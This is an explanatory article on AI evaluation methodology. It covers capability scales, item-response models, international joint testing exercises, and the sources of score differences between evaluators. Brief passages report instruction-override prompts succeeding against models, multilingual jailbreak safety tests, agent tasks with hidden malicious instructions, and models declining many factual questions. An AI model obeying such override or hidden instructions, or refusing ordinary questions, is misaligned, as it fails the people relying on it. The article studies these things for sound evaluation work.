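### Does twice the horizon mean twice the ability?

Working time has a true zero, so a 4-hour horizon is twice as long as a 2-hour one, but Lewis argues that working time is not a ratio scale of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, the 426-minute gain between these two versions would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

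Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task. Steady improvement in a model would then appear as exponential growth in its time horizon. The growth is real on either view, and someone interested in how much human working time AI can replace may reasonably prefer to measure in minutes. Lewis accepts that the choice of scale is partly a matter of interpretation.

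Taking the logarithm of the horizon, so that each doubling counts as one step, doesn't quite solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating the time tasks take humans to how hard they were for 26 models. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for the models than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line did. It doesn't cover tasks longer than those in the set, where the relation could be flat or steep again.

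### Ability from item-response models

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks at the same time. A common version is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's slope, which describes how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. Ability is *latent*, meaning nobody observes it directly. Analysts choose the values of θ, a and b that best explain all the results together.

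Suppose model M has an ability of 1 and model N an ability of 0, and three tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, each with a slope of 1. On the hardest task, M's chance is 1/(1 + e^1), or 27%. Now multiply every ability and difficulty by 10, add 100, and divide the slopes by 10. M's ability becomes 110 and N's 100. The hardest task has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1, so M's chance is again 1/(1 + e^(−0.1(110 − 120))), or 27%. The other predictions stay the same too:

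| Difficulty, first scale | Difficulty, second scale | M's chance of success | N's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | 100 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 120 | 27% | 12% |

This works for any shift k and any positive stretch c:

(a/c) × [(cθ + k) − (cb + k)] = a(θ − b)

No test result can show which scale is right, so the zero and the unit are conventions. Scores of 110 for M and 100 for N therefore don't mean that M is 10% more capable. The ratio between two gaps, however, is the same on both scales. If a third model has an ability of 3 on the first scale, or 130 on the second, its lead over M is twice M's lead over N on either scale.

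The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, is a scale of this kind. According to Lewis, it combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, treating each benchmark as a single task and using the score in place of P. Epoch once gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it chose a different zero and unit. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports values of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

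METR's formula is an item-response model in which ability is the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the human time. Because METR takes difficulty from human times, it doesn't have to choose a zero and a unit by convention. Nguyen and Fithian call this *capability anchoring*. But the abilities from their own item-response model, once shifted and stretched, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their improved horizon estimates did. They suspect that METR's chart may track latent ability more than human time.

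Lewis doubts that even the intervals on such scales are real. In the example, going from 27% to 50% on a task and going from 73% to 88% each count as one unit. These steps are equal because the scale uses a logistic curve, but other curves can fit benchmark data equally well. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, the data determine only the order of the models. He concedes that the choice of a single curve mainly affects the details of the index, since its broad pattern looks much the same even using only the ranking.

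A change in the collection of benchmarks may be a bigger problem. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, about when developers introduced models trained to reason at length. Many new maths and coding benchmarks appeared at the same time, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He suspects this accounts for part of the acceleration, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch found the same acceleration in two of three other measures, which counts against his explanation unless those measures changed in a similar way, as he thinks they may have.

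An index also hides differences between fields. On Epoch's mathematics benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, but on software engineering it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. Which model scores higher overall depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes.

Latent ability has one practical advantage for comparisons between laboratories, which is that they don't all have to use the same tasks. If two laboratories have only some models in common, they can use those to convert between their scales. Suppose two downloadable models have abilities of 0.5 and 1.5 in one laboratory and 120 and 140 in the other. The conversion is then:

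θ_2 = 20 × θ_1 + 110

A third shared model with an ability of 2 in the first laboratory should have an ability near 150 in the second. If the difference from 150 is too large to be noise, the laboratories' tasks are probably measuring different abilities, or their test set-ups favour different models.

### Does AI evaluation need a theory of measurement?

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that a formal theory of AI measurement would make results comparable between research groups and help laboratories replicate one another's work. He draws on the representational theory of measurement, in which numbers measure something only if the relations between the numbers match the relations between the things being measured. Before giving models a capability score, evaluators would have to define "at least as capable as" and check that it behaves like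 "greater than or equal to".

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are each better than the other in at least one field. If "at least as capable" means at least as good in every field, neither model is at least as capable as the other, and no single number can represent the relation. Evaluators can still rank the models by comparing them in one field or by choosing how much weight to give each field. Evaluators who follow the theory would have to say that they had chosen weights, though they couldn't use it to decide which weights to choose. Keller and colleagues see a similar need, since many evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured.

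Perrier considers the objection that ordinary statistics may be enough. He replies that groups using their own untested measures can't compare their results without agreed definitions and scales. The objection has some force for a fixed-protocol test, in which the protocol defines the quantity being measured. Rockwell hardness, for example, needed a detailed procedure more than it needed a theory of hardness.

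Lewis is more pessimistic about what a theory could achieve. Even if a set of tasks met every condition for an interval scale, it would measure how well models solve those tasks, and how that relates to general ability would still be unknown. He leaves open whether people should talk less about "AI capability" as a single quantity or wait for a theory like the one thermodynamics provided for temperature.

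Metrologists have started to work on the problem. Duncan, in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, proposes extending traceability to the data and algorithms in AI systems. To make capability traceable, the chain of calibrations would need a reference at the top, and so far the only ones available are chosen task sets or models. Hoffmann, in *Getting the Measure of AI*, sets out principles from a meeting at NPL that favour judging an AI system by its intended purpose and its effects in the real world. Such measures would differ between uses, which makes a universal scale less important.

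The history of temperature suggests that laboratories can, within limits, compare results before they have a theory of what they are measuring. In the eighteenth century, instrument makers marked thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. Two mercury thermometers made this way agreed well. A mercury and an alcohol thermometer agreed at both fixed points but differed by several degrees in between, because the two liquids expand differently. Thermodynamics did not provide a definition of temperature independent of the liquid until the nineteenth century.

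## Cases in which several organisations tested the same AI model

In autumn 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same tests on one AI model and published their scores side by side. Two larger joint exercises followed in 2025. These exercises are the closest AI counterpart so far to an international clock comparison, although the institutes cared more about learning how to test models together than about the scores.

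### The 2024 pilot

For the pilot, the three institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B. Its developer, Meta, had published the weights, so all three could test the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which they belonged, reported scores from all three on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. Only the US institute ran a third benchmark, in fourteen languages. The network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, but this mattered little for a trial of the process.

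On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, but their first results differed by more than 5 percentage points.

The teams met every week, shared their code and output logs, and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to token limits and to *output parsing*, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. A question counts as wrong if the model runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning, or if the program fails to recognise a correct answer. After the teams aligned their set-ups, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

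| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The benchmark's F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model answers "Denver Broncos team", two of its three words are correct (a precision of 2/3) and the answer includes both words of the correct one (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.8. A full sentence containing the name would score lower, so a prompt that specifies how to phrase answers can raise the model's score even if its reading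 comprehension is no better.

The US and UK scores differ by 9.4 points, about 19 times their combined uncertainty. They could both be right, whereas a gap that large between two clocks of the same kind would mean that at least one was wrong. The US and UK prompts differed in both their reasoning and their instructions, so the scores don't show which difference mattered.

In the SQuAD2.0 runs, the UK and Singapore teams used basic prompts instead of trying for the best possible score, so this wasn't quite a free-protocol test either. The US result is the most useful of the three for someone who wants to know what the model can do. The network's remedy was to report the range of scores across several prompting strategies.

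### What the error bars measure

The network did not define its ± figures, but they match the statistical uncertainty of a percentage. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, which gives:

US: √(0.964 × 0.036/1319) ≈ 0.0051, or 0.5 points

UK: √(0.948 × 0.052/1319) ≈ 0.0061, or 0.6 points

The same formula reproduces the SQuAD2.0 figures if the institutes used its public set of about 11,900 questions.

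These error bars describe how much the score might change if someone wrote another 1,319 questions of the same kind. They are not suited to judging the difference between two institutes that used the same questions, because a set that happens to be easy is easy for both, and most of that error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Sharing a laser helped the Boulder clocks in a similar way.

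A *paired comparison* takes this into account by going through the results question by question. Let b be the number of questions that the model got right only in the US run, and c the number it got right only in the UK run. All other questions drop out:

difference = (b − c)/n

u(difference) ≈ √(b + c)/n

The US and UK scores differ by 1.6 points, or about 21 questions. The model got roughly 48 questions wrong in the US run and 69 in the UK run, but the published totals don't show how many it got wrong in both. The table gives three possibilities.

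| Wrong in both runs | Right only in US run (b) | Right only in UK run (c) | Uncertainty of the difference, in points | Difference divided by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 0.35 | 4.6 |
| 28 | 41 | 20 | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 66 | 45 | 0.80 | 2.0 |

The last row gives the uncertainty if the mistakes in the two runs were unrelated. An analyst who treated the two published error bars as independent would get the same figure, 0.80. But both institutes tested the same model, which probably failed many of the same questions both times. The evidence for a real difference between the two set-ups is therefore likely to be stronger than it appears from the error bars, and an E_n score calculated from them would be too small.

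*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and at a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable one. Two identical set-ups should then give nearly identical answers, so even a gap of a few questions would probably have a cause other than chance. The network did not explain the remaining 1.6 points. One possible cause is the worked examples, since the UK institute apparently used different ones from the other two.

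### What joint debugging gained and what it cost

Singapore's correction changed its score by 6.3 points, or 83 questions. This change was nearly eight times the statistical uncertainty of the first score, and repeating the test with the same code would not have revealed the problem.

The teams also had an advantage over the clock groups in finding the cause. The Boulder researchers could no longer run their old system beside the new one, but an AI evaluator who keeps the transcripts can reread them, or rescore them with a corrected program, months later.

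However, debugging together made the final agreement much weaker evidence. The three institutes worked through their differences openly, whereas the pilot laboratory in a key comparison does not tell participants the size or direction of an anomaly. If Singapore's set-up had also contained a fault that raised its score by one point, nobody would have had much reason to look for it.

The final scores of 96.2% and 96.4% therefore show that two institutes can make their set-ups match. The first result of 89.9% is a better guide to how well they agree without help, and the network deserves credit for publishing it.

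Only some of what the teams changed was clearly a mistake. A parsing fault resembles an arithmetic error, which a laboratory in a key comparison may correct, but the token limit is part of the evaluation protocol. Under key comparison rules, a score obtained with a low limit would probably have stood, and Singapore could have asked for a second comparison. That would have been a fair test with questions that nobody had used for debugging.

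The network drew a similar lesson. It discussed having researchers fix and record their methods before they begin (*pre-registration*) and agree in advance on how to report negative results.

### The multilingual exercise

The second exercise, in February 2025, had one strand on cybersecurity and another on whether models' safeguards work in different languages. The language strand, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts, many of them designed to get the model to do something harmful. The main measure was the percentage of answers that were acceptable, meaning that they were relevant and didn't enable harm.

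Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and had a third model judge the answers. Annotators from the participating institutes then judged the answers in languages they knew. For most languages, the exercise could therefore test whether people and the judge model agreed about an answer, but not whether two institutes would get the same answers from the same tested model.

Australia and Japan came closer to a replication by running the Mandarin and Japanese prompts themselves with the same settings. They wanted to see whether the *inference environment*, the hardware and software that run the model, affected the results. A fixed-protocol test is well suited to this question, but the exercise's main findings don't include an answer.

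Japan reported some results from its own runs. Prompts designed to override a model's instructions succeeded against one of the models 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But Japan scored these runs automatically, while the exercise's main safety figures use human judgements. A difference between Japan's results and the main figures could therefore come from the scoring as easily as from the computers.

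Scoring alone could have a large effect on the results. Japanese annotators checked 400 answers from one model and marked 81 as unacceptable, whereas the judge model had marked 41. The acceptability rate was therefore 90% under the judge model's scoring and 80% under the annotators'. The other model's rates were 97% and 93%, so its lead was 7 points under the judge model's scoring and 13 under the annotators'.

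Human annotators aren't a fixed reference either. Korea's four reviewers disagreed in several cases, and reviewers sometimes reversed their own judgements on a second look. The law also differs between countries. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian annotators pointed out that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested a violation there.

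The Japanese annotators could see which model had written an answer and what the judge model had decided. They recommended hiding both in future, for much the same reason that key comparisons keep results confidential at first. An annotator who has seen the judge model's verdict may lean towards it, and the two would then appear to agree more than if they had scored independently. In the next exercise, the organisers kept the judge models' verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

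Singapore also ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese ones twice. It found the results consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis, but this tested only repeatability within one institute.

### The agent exercise

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested *agents*, models that plan and carry out tasks using tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, and the United States was not one of them.

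Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore again ran the main tests, once for each combination of model and language, and the other institutes translated tasks and judged the results.

For the same model in that single English run, Canada's section of the report gives a pass rate of 57.1%, Korea's 59.5% and France's 60%. Seah and colleagues don't explain the gap, but small differences in counting would be enough to produce it. A rate of 57.1% corresponds to 89 passes in 156 tasks. If six of the failures were reclassified as impossible to assess and left out of the total, the rate would rise to 59.3%.

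Two judge models also scored the agents. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that they disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on average, with rates in individual languages ranging from 15% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, for example when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, but they were stricter in Mandarin.

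Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so an average disagreement of 23% doesn't show how far off the final score will be. In Japan's analysis of one agent working in English, the judge passed 66% of the openly malicious tasks, and human annotators passed 49%. On harmless tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in the material, the judge passed 26% and the humans 66%. The judge was too lenient on the first kind of task and far too strict on the second, so its overall score would depend on how many of each the test contained.

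The cybersecurity strand, led by the UK institute, had the basic elements of a proper interlaboratory comparison. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode has 79 tasks that proved much easier. To keep their set-ups consistent, the institutes agreed on baseline settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same basic tools.

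Three institutes using the same models, tasks and settings could have shown how closely scores agree under a fixed protocol, but Seah and colleagues don't report the baseline scores separately for each institute. They combined the runs in a statistical model with terms for factors such as temperature, prompts and tools, but none for the institute. Each institute also varied different settings, so an unnoticed fault in one institute's servers could be mistaken for an effect of the setting that institute was varying.

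Publishing the separate scores would have been worthwhile, because the test was precise enough. In one set of baseline runs, the better model, labelled Model E, succeeded in 67.5% of its InterCode attempts. With ten attempts at each of 79 tasks, the uncertainty from random variation between attempts is at most:

√(0.675 × 0.325/790) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

The difference between two institutes' scores would then have an uncertainty of at most 2.4 points, so a fault that changed one score by six points would probably have been noticeable. The uncertainty from having only 79 tasks is about 5 points, but it would largely cancel in the difference because the institutes used the same tasks.

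The institutes found faults by reading transcripts. A keyword search turned up signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode attempts and 40% of Model F's. Both models failed one task all ten times, and Seah and colleagues show an example in which the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The researchers consider the affected tasks still solvable by other means, but they warn that the scores may be too low.

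Comparing results between institutes could reveal a broken connection at one of them, but not the wrong file name, which was in the task they shared. Similarly, a frequency ratio can't reveal an error common to both clocks. Clock groups look for such errors by comparing clocks of different designs. AI evaluators would need to use different tasks for the same ability, or have someone read the transcripts.

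The report also swaps two models' results in its list of key findings. According to the detailed results, Model E did worse at higher temperatures, while Model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's summary repeats the error. In a key comparison, every participant has a chance to catch such errors in the confidential first draft.

### Tests that were complementary

Some well-known joint tests were not meant as replications. In late 2024 the UK and US AI Safety Institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institutes covered similar subjects, including biology, cybersecurity and software development, but each mostly used its own tasks and methods.

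The US institute tested o1's hacking skills on 40 public challenges. The model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the other models it tested. The UK institute used 47 challenges, some of them private. The model solved 36% of those the institute called apprentice level, compared with 46% for the best other model.

One institute found o1 ahead of its rivals and the other found it behind. Both may well be right, because they used different tasks and so didn't measure the same quantity. In the same way, a strontium frequency measured in London can't contradict a ytterbium frequency measured in Turin. Using separate tests gave the institutes a broader view of the model before its release, which was probably more useful to them than a replication, but they couldn't use either result to check the other.

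In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings that August. The tests covered areas such as making up facts, resisting manipulation and helping with misuse. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

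An outside test like this can expose weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss. It somewhat resembles sending a transportable clock to another laboratory to be compared with equipment that its owners did not build. But the clock groups measured the same ratio at both sites, whereas the two companies did not set out to repeat each other's measurements. Each company also knew its own models much better than the other's, which could have affected how well its tests suited the models.

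### Since 2025

The network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members committed to focusing more on the science of measurement. But they don't appear to have published another joint test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examined each institute's role in the three exercises, found none by November 2026.

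The network has worked on written guidance instead. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is its first best-practice document. It recommends checking whether others have already reported results on a benchmark, since these can help validate a new score. It does not cover how to interpret results and leaves most agent-specific problems to other documents.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive details such as test material on biological weapons. Another institute could then repeat those tests only if it received the material in confidence.

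## Why evaluators get different scores for the same model

In 2023, scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% were circulating for LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that puts the questions to the model and scores its answers (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, *Every Eval Ever*, 2026). In tests of agents, many people also use "harness" to mean the scaffold.

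A clock laboratory with a discrepancy like this would go through its uncertainty budget line by line. AI evaluators rarely have such a budget. The error bars in the 2024 pilot accounted only for the limited number of questions, and Keller and colleagues list as an open question how to identify and quantify the sources of uncertainty in a test. But an evaluator can still copy the layout of a clock budget, which has a line for each source, a correction where the direction of the error is known, and an uncertainty for whatever remains.

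### The questions and the model's randomness

A model that chooses its tokens partly at random may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A benchmark also contains only some of the questions its creators could have written. The choice of questions is a source of error only if the score is meant to measure performance on more than those questions.

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses separate names for the two possible targets. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions.

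Suppose the model has a chance p_i of answering question i correctly, and the average of these chances is p̄. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result then has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = σ_b² + σ_w²

The between-question variance σ_b² is the variance of the chances p_i. The within-question variance σ_w² is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), and it is zero if the model always gets the same result on the same question. With n questions and k attempts at each, the standard uncertainties are:

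u(benchmark accuracy) = √(σ_w²/(nk))

u(generalized accuracy) = √(σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk))

For a model that scores 60%, the two variances add up to 0.24. If they are 0.15 between questions and 0.09 within them, the uncertainties in percentage points are:

| Questions | Attempts at each | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
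| 400 | 5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Repeating the same 100 questions can make the benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, but it can't reduce the uncertainty of the generalized accuracy below 3.9 points. An evaluator who treated 500 attempts at 100 questions as 500 independent results would get an uncertainty of 2.2 points, which is too large for the benchmark accuracy and about half the correct value for the generalized accuracy.

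An evaluator has to run the model on each question more than once to separate the two variances. Researchers at Princeton ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. It points out that two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently, because one may fail the same tasks every time while the other fails different tasks in each run.

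The NIST report estimates the variances with a *generalized linear mixed model*. A common form is an item-response model that treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tried the method on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions).

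NIST's summary, *New Report*, says the mixed model gave about the same scores as plain averages but smaller uncertainties for generalized accuracy. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about the questions, and an evaluator has to check those assumptions. The summary also says that two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator may then safely say that one model beat the other on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it is better at such questions in general.

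Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why it helps to separate the variance between questions from the variance between repeated attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on both tasks, which were solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts on the table task than on the logic task, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. An evaluator estimating generalized accuracy would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task and more from extra attempts on the logic task.

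### Prompts and answer parsing

Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond. All four use the same 198 questions, but each gives the model different instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

This doesn't mean that the prompt was worth six points. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw scores vary in the same range without any change to the program. To isolate the effect of the prompt, an evaluator can repeat the test several times with each prompt and subtract the random part:

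s_prompt² = s_total² − s_random²

If the scores for different prompts have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and chance alone would produce 1.5, the prompts account for a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2 points.

Agents can be more sensitive to wording than to real technical failures. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with problems such as a tool timing out, but could fail a task when someone phrased the same request differently.

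The program that extracts and scores the answers is easier to check because the evaluator doesn't have to run the model again. They can rescore the saved answers with a second program and read the ones on which the two programs disagree. In the 2024 pilot, fixing the parsing and the token limit together raised Singapore's GSM8K score by 6.3 points. Harnesses can also differ in what they count as an answer. On a multiple-choice question, one might use the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability, and another might use the most probable of the four full answers.

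### Scaffolds

According to Epoch AI, the scaffold affects agent tests more than any other choice in the set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15%. Epoch AI doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but percentage points are the natural reading. A relative change of 11% to a score of 65% would be only about 7 points.

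Some recent differences on ARC-AGI-3 are much larger. In this benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out their rules and goals. Its score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests models with two scaffolds. The *Standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the model developer's own features for long tasks, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense older parts of the conversation (OpenAI calls this condensing *compaction*).

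In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize had already published a fuller comparison for an earlier model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort in the table is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

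| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. Combining the separate lines of an ordinary uncertainty budget is based on the assumption that each source has about the same effect whatever the other settings are. That assumption fails here, so an evaluator would have to test the adapter and effort level together.

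In July 2026, OpenAI had already investigated a low score on the standard harness with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each move. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later runs with GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

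But The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two features and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. The model must also account for a good deal of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, although the two models were run with different scaffolds. The lower score comes from the standard harness, and the higher one matches the adapter result. With the standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%.

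### Token and attempt limits

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an extreme case of a model running out of tokens. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, scored 7.9% on a 500-question maths test. On 93% of the problems, it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. With its long reasoning mode off, it scored between 44% and 52% at the same limit. A higher limit would probably not have helped, because the model was stuck repeating itself. Epoch AI rarely saw such loops in the larger open models it tested.

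An evaluator can find out how much a token limit matters by counting the attempts that reach it. If 4% of attempts do, raising the limit can add at most 4 percentage points to the score through those attempts. Rerunning them with more tokens measures the actual gain.

The number of attempts and the rule for counting them can have a much larger effect, as with the model that could score 16%, 30% or 83% on the same tasks. This difference is also the easiest to remove, because if both laboratories keep the result of every attempt, either can recalculate its score by the other's rule.

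### Hosting, precision and silent updates

Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, with everything else unchanged, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned empty answers or cut answers off below their advertised limit. At one provider, the reasoning-effort setting never reached gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Providers also did noticeably worse with a new model than with an established one.

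Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the provider still returned an error after three retries, a rule it doesn't use in its regular tests. Some of the score differences therefore come from overloaded servers rather than worse answers.

The interface between the evaluator's software and the model, called an *API*, can also change the score. MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on τ-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and a widely used standard one. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both figures come from developers that recommend the interfaces they tested, but another laboratory could check them by running the same tasks with each interface.

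Scores can differ because computers round their results. A provider may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (*quantization*). Rounding also depends on how the provider divides the calculation among its chips, which Epoch AI says has a measurable but small effect. An evaluator who wants to detect quantization from outside needs a correctly installed local copy for comparison, and not every provider exposes the settings this comparison requires.

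A developer can also change a model without changing its name, and providers often fix faults in the weeks after a release. A general figure for this would be of little use in an uncertainty budget, since one update may change nothing and the next a great deal. An evaluator can instead run a small set of questions many times before and after the main test, much as the clock teams checked that their transportable clocks had the same frequency ratio at both sites. With 500 attempts each time and the within-question variance used above, the uncertainty of the change would be √2 × 1.3, or about 1.9 points. The check would detect a drop of ten points but could easily miss a drop of two.

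### Grader error

Suppose a grader wrongly passes a fraction α of the bad answers and wrongly fails a fraction β of the good ones. If the true success rate is p, the score will be:

p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

If a grader marks 20% of successes as failures and 20% of failures as successes (α = β = 20%), a model that succeeds half the time scores 50%, because the errors cancel. But a model that succeeds 80% of the time scores 68%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 32%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 36. Error rates of this size are realistic. In the 2025 agent exercise, the two judge models disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time.

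To measure α and β, people have to grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the first grader's verdicts. These people can also make mistakes, and the answer key can be wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench that made some agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. When they kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved.

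When judge models grade many answers in one batch, a verdict can also depend on the verdicts before it. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) represents this with a mixed model that includes the preceding verdicts. To test the model, the researchers collected 100 new batches in shuffled order and measured how often a pass or a fail followed an earlier pass or fail. Of 36 such frequencies, 34 fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals, about as many as expected. As a remedy, they study randomising the order of the answers and averaging the results.

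### Faulty tasks and training on the test

A broken environment can make a task impossible or much too easy, and some environments are too troublesome to run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested two of its models. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network in every run they completed, but the institute disclosed that a set-up error had given them extra access at the start.

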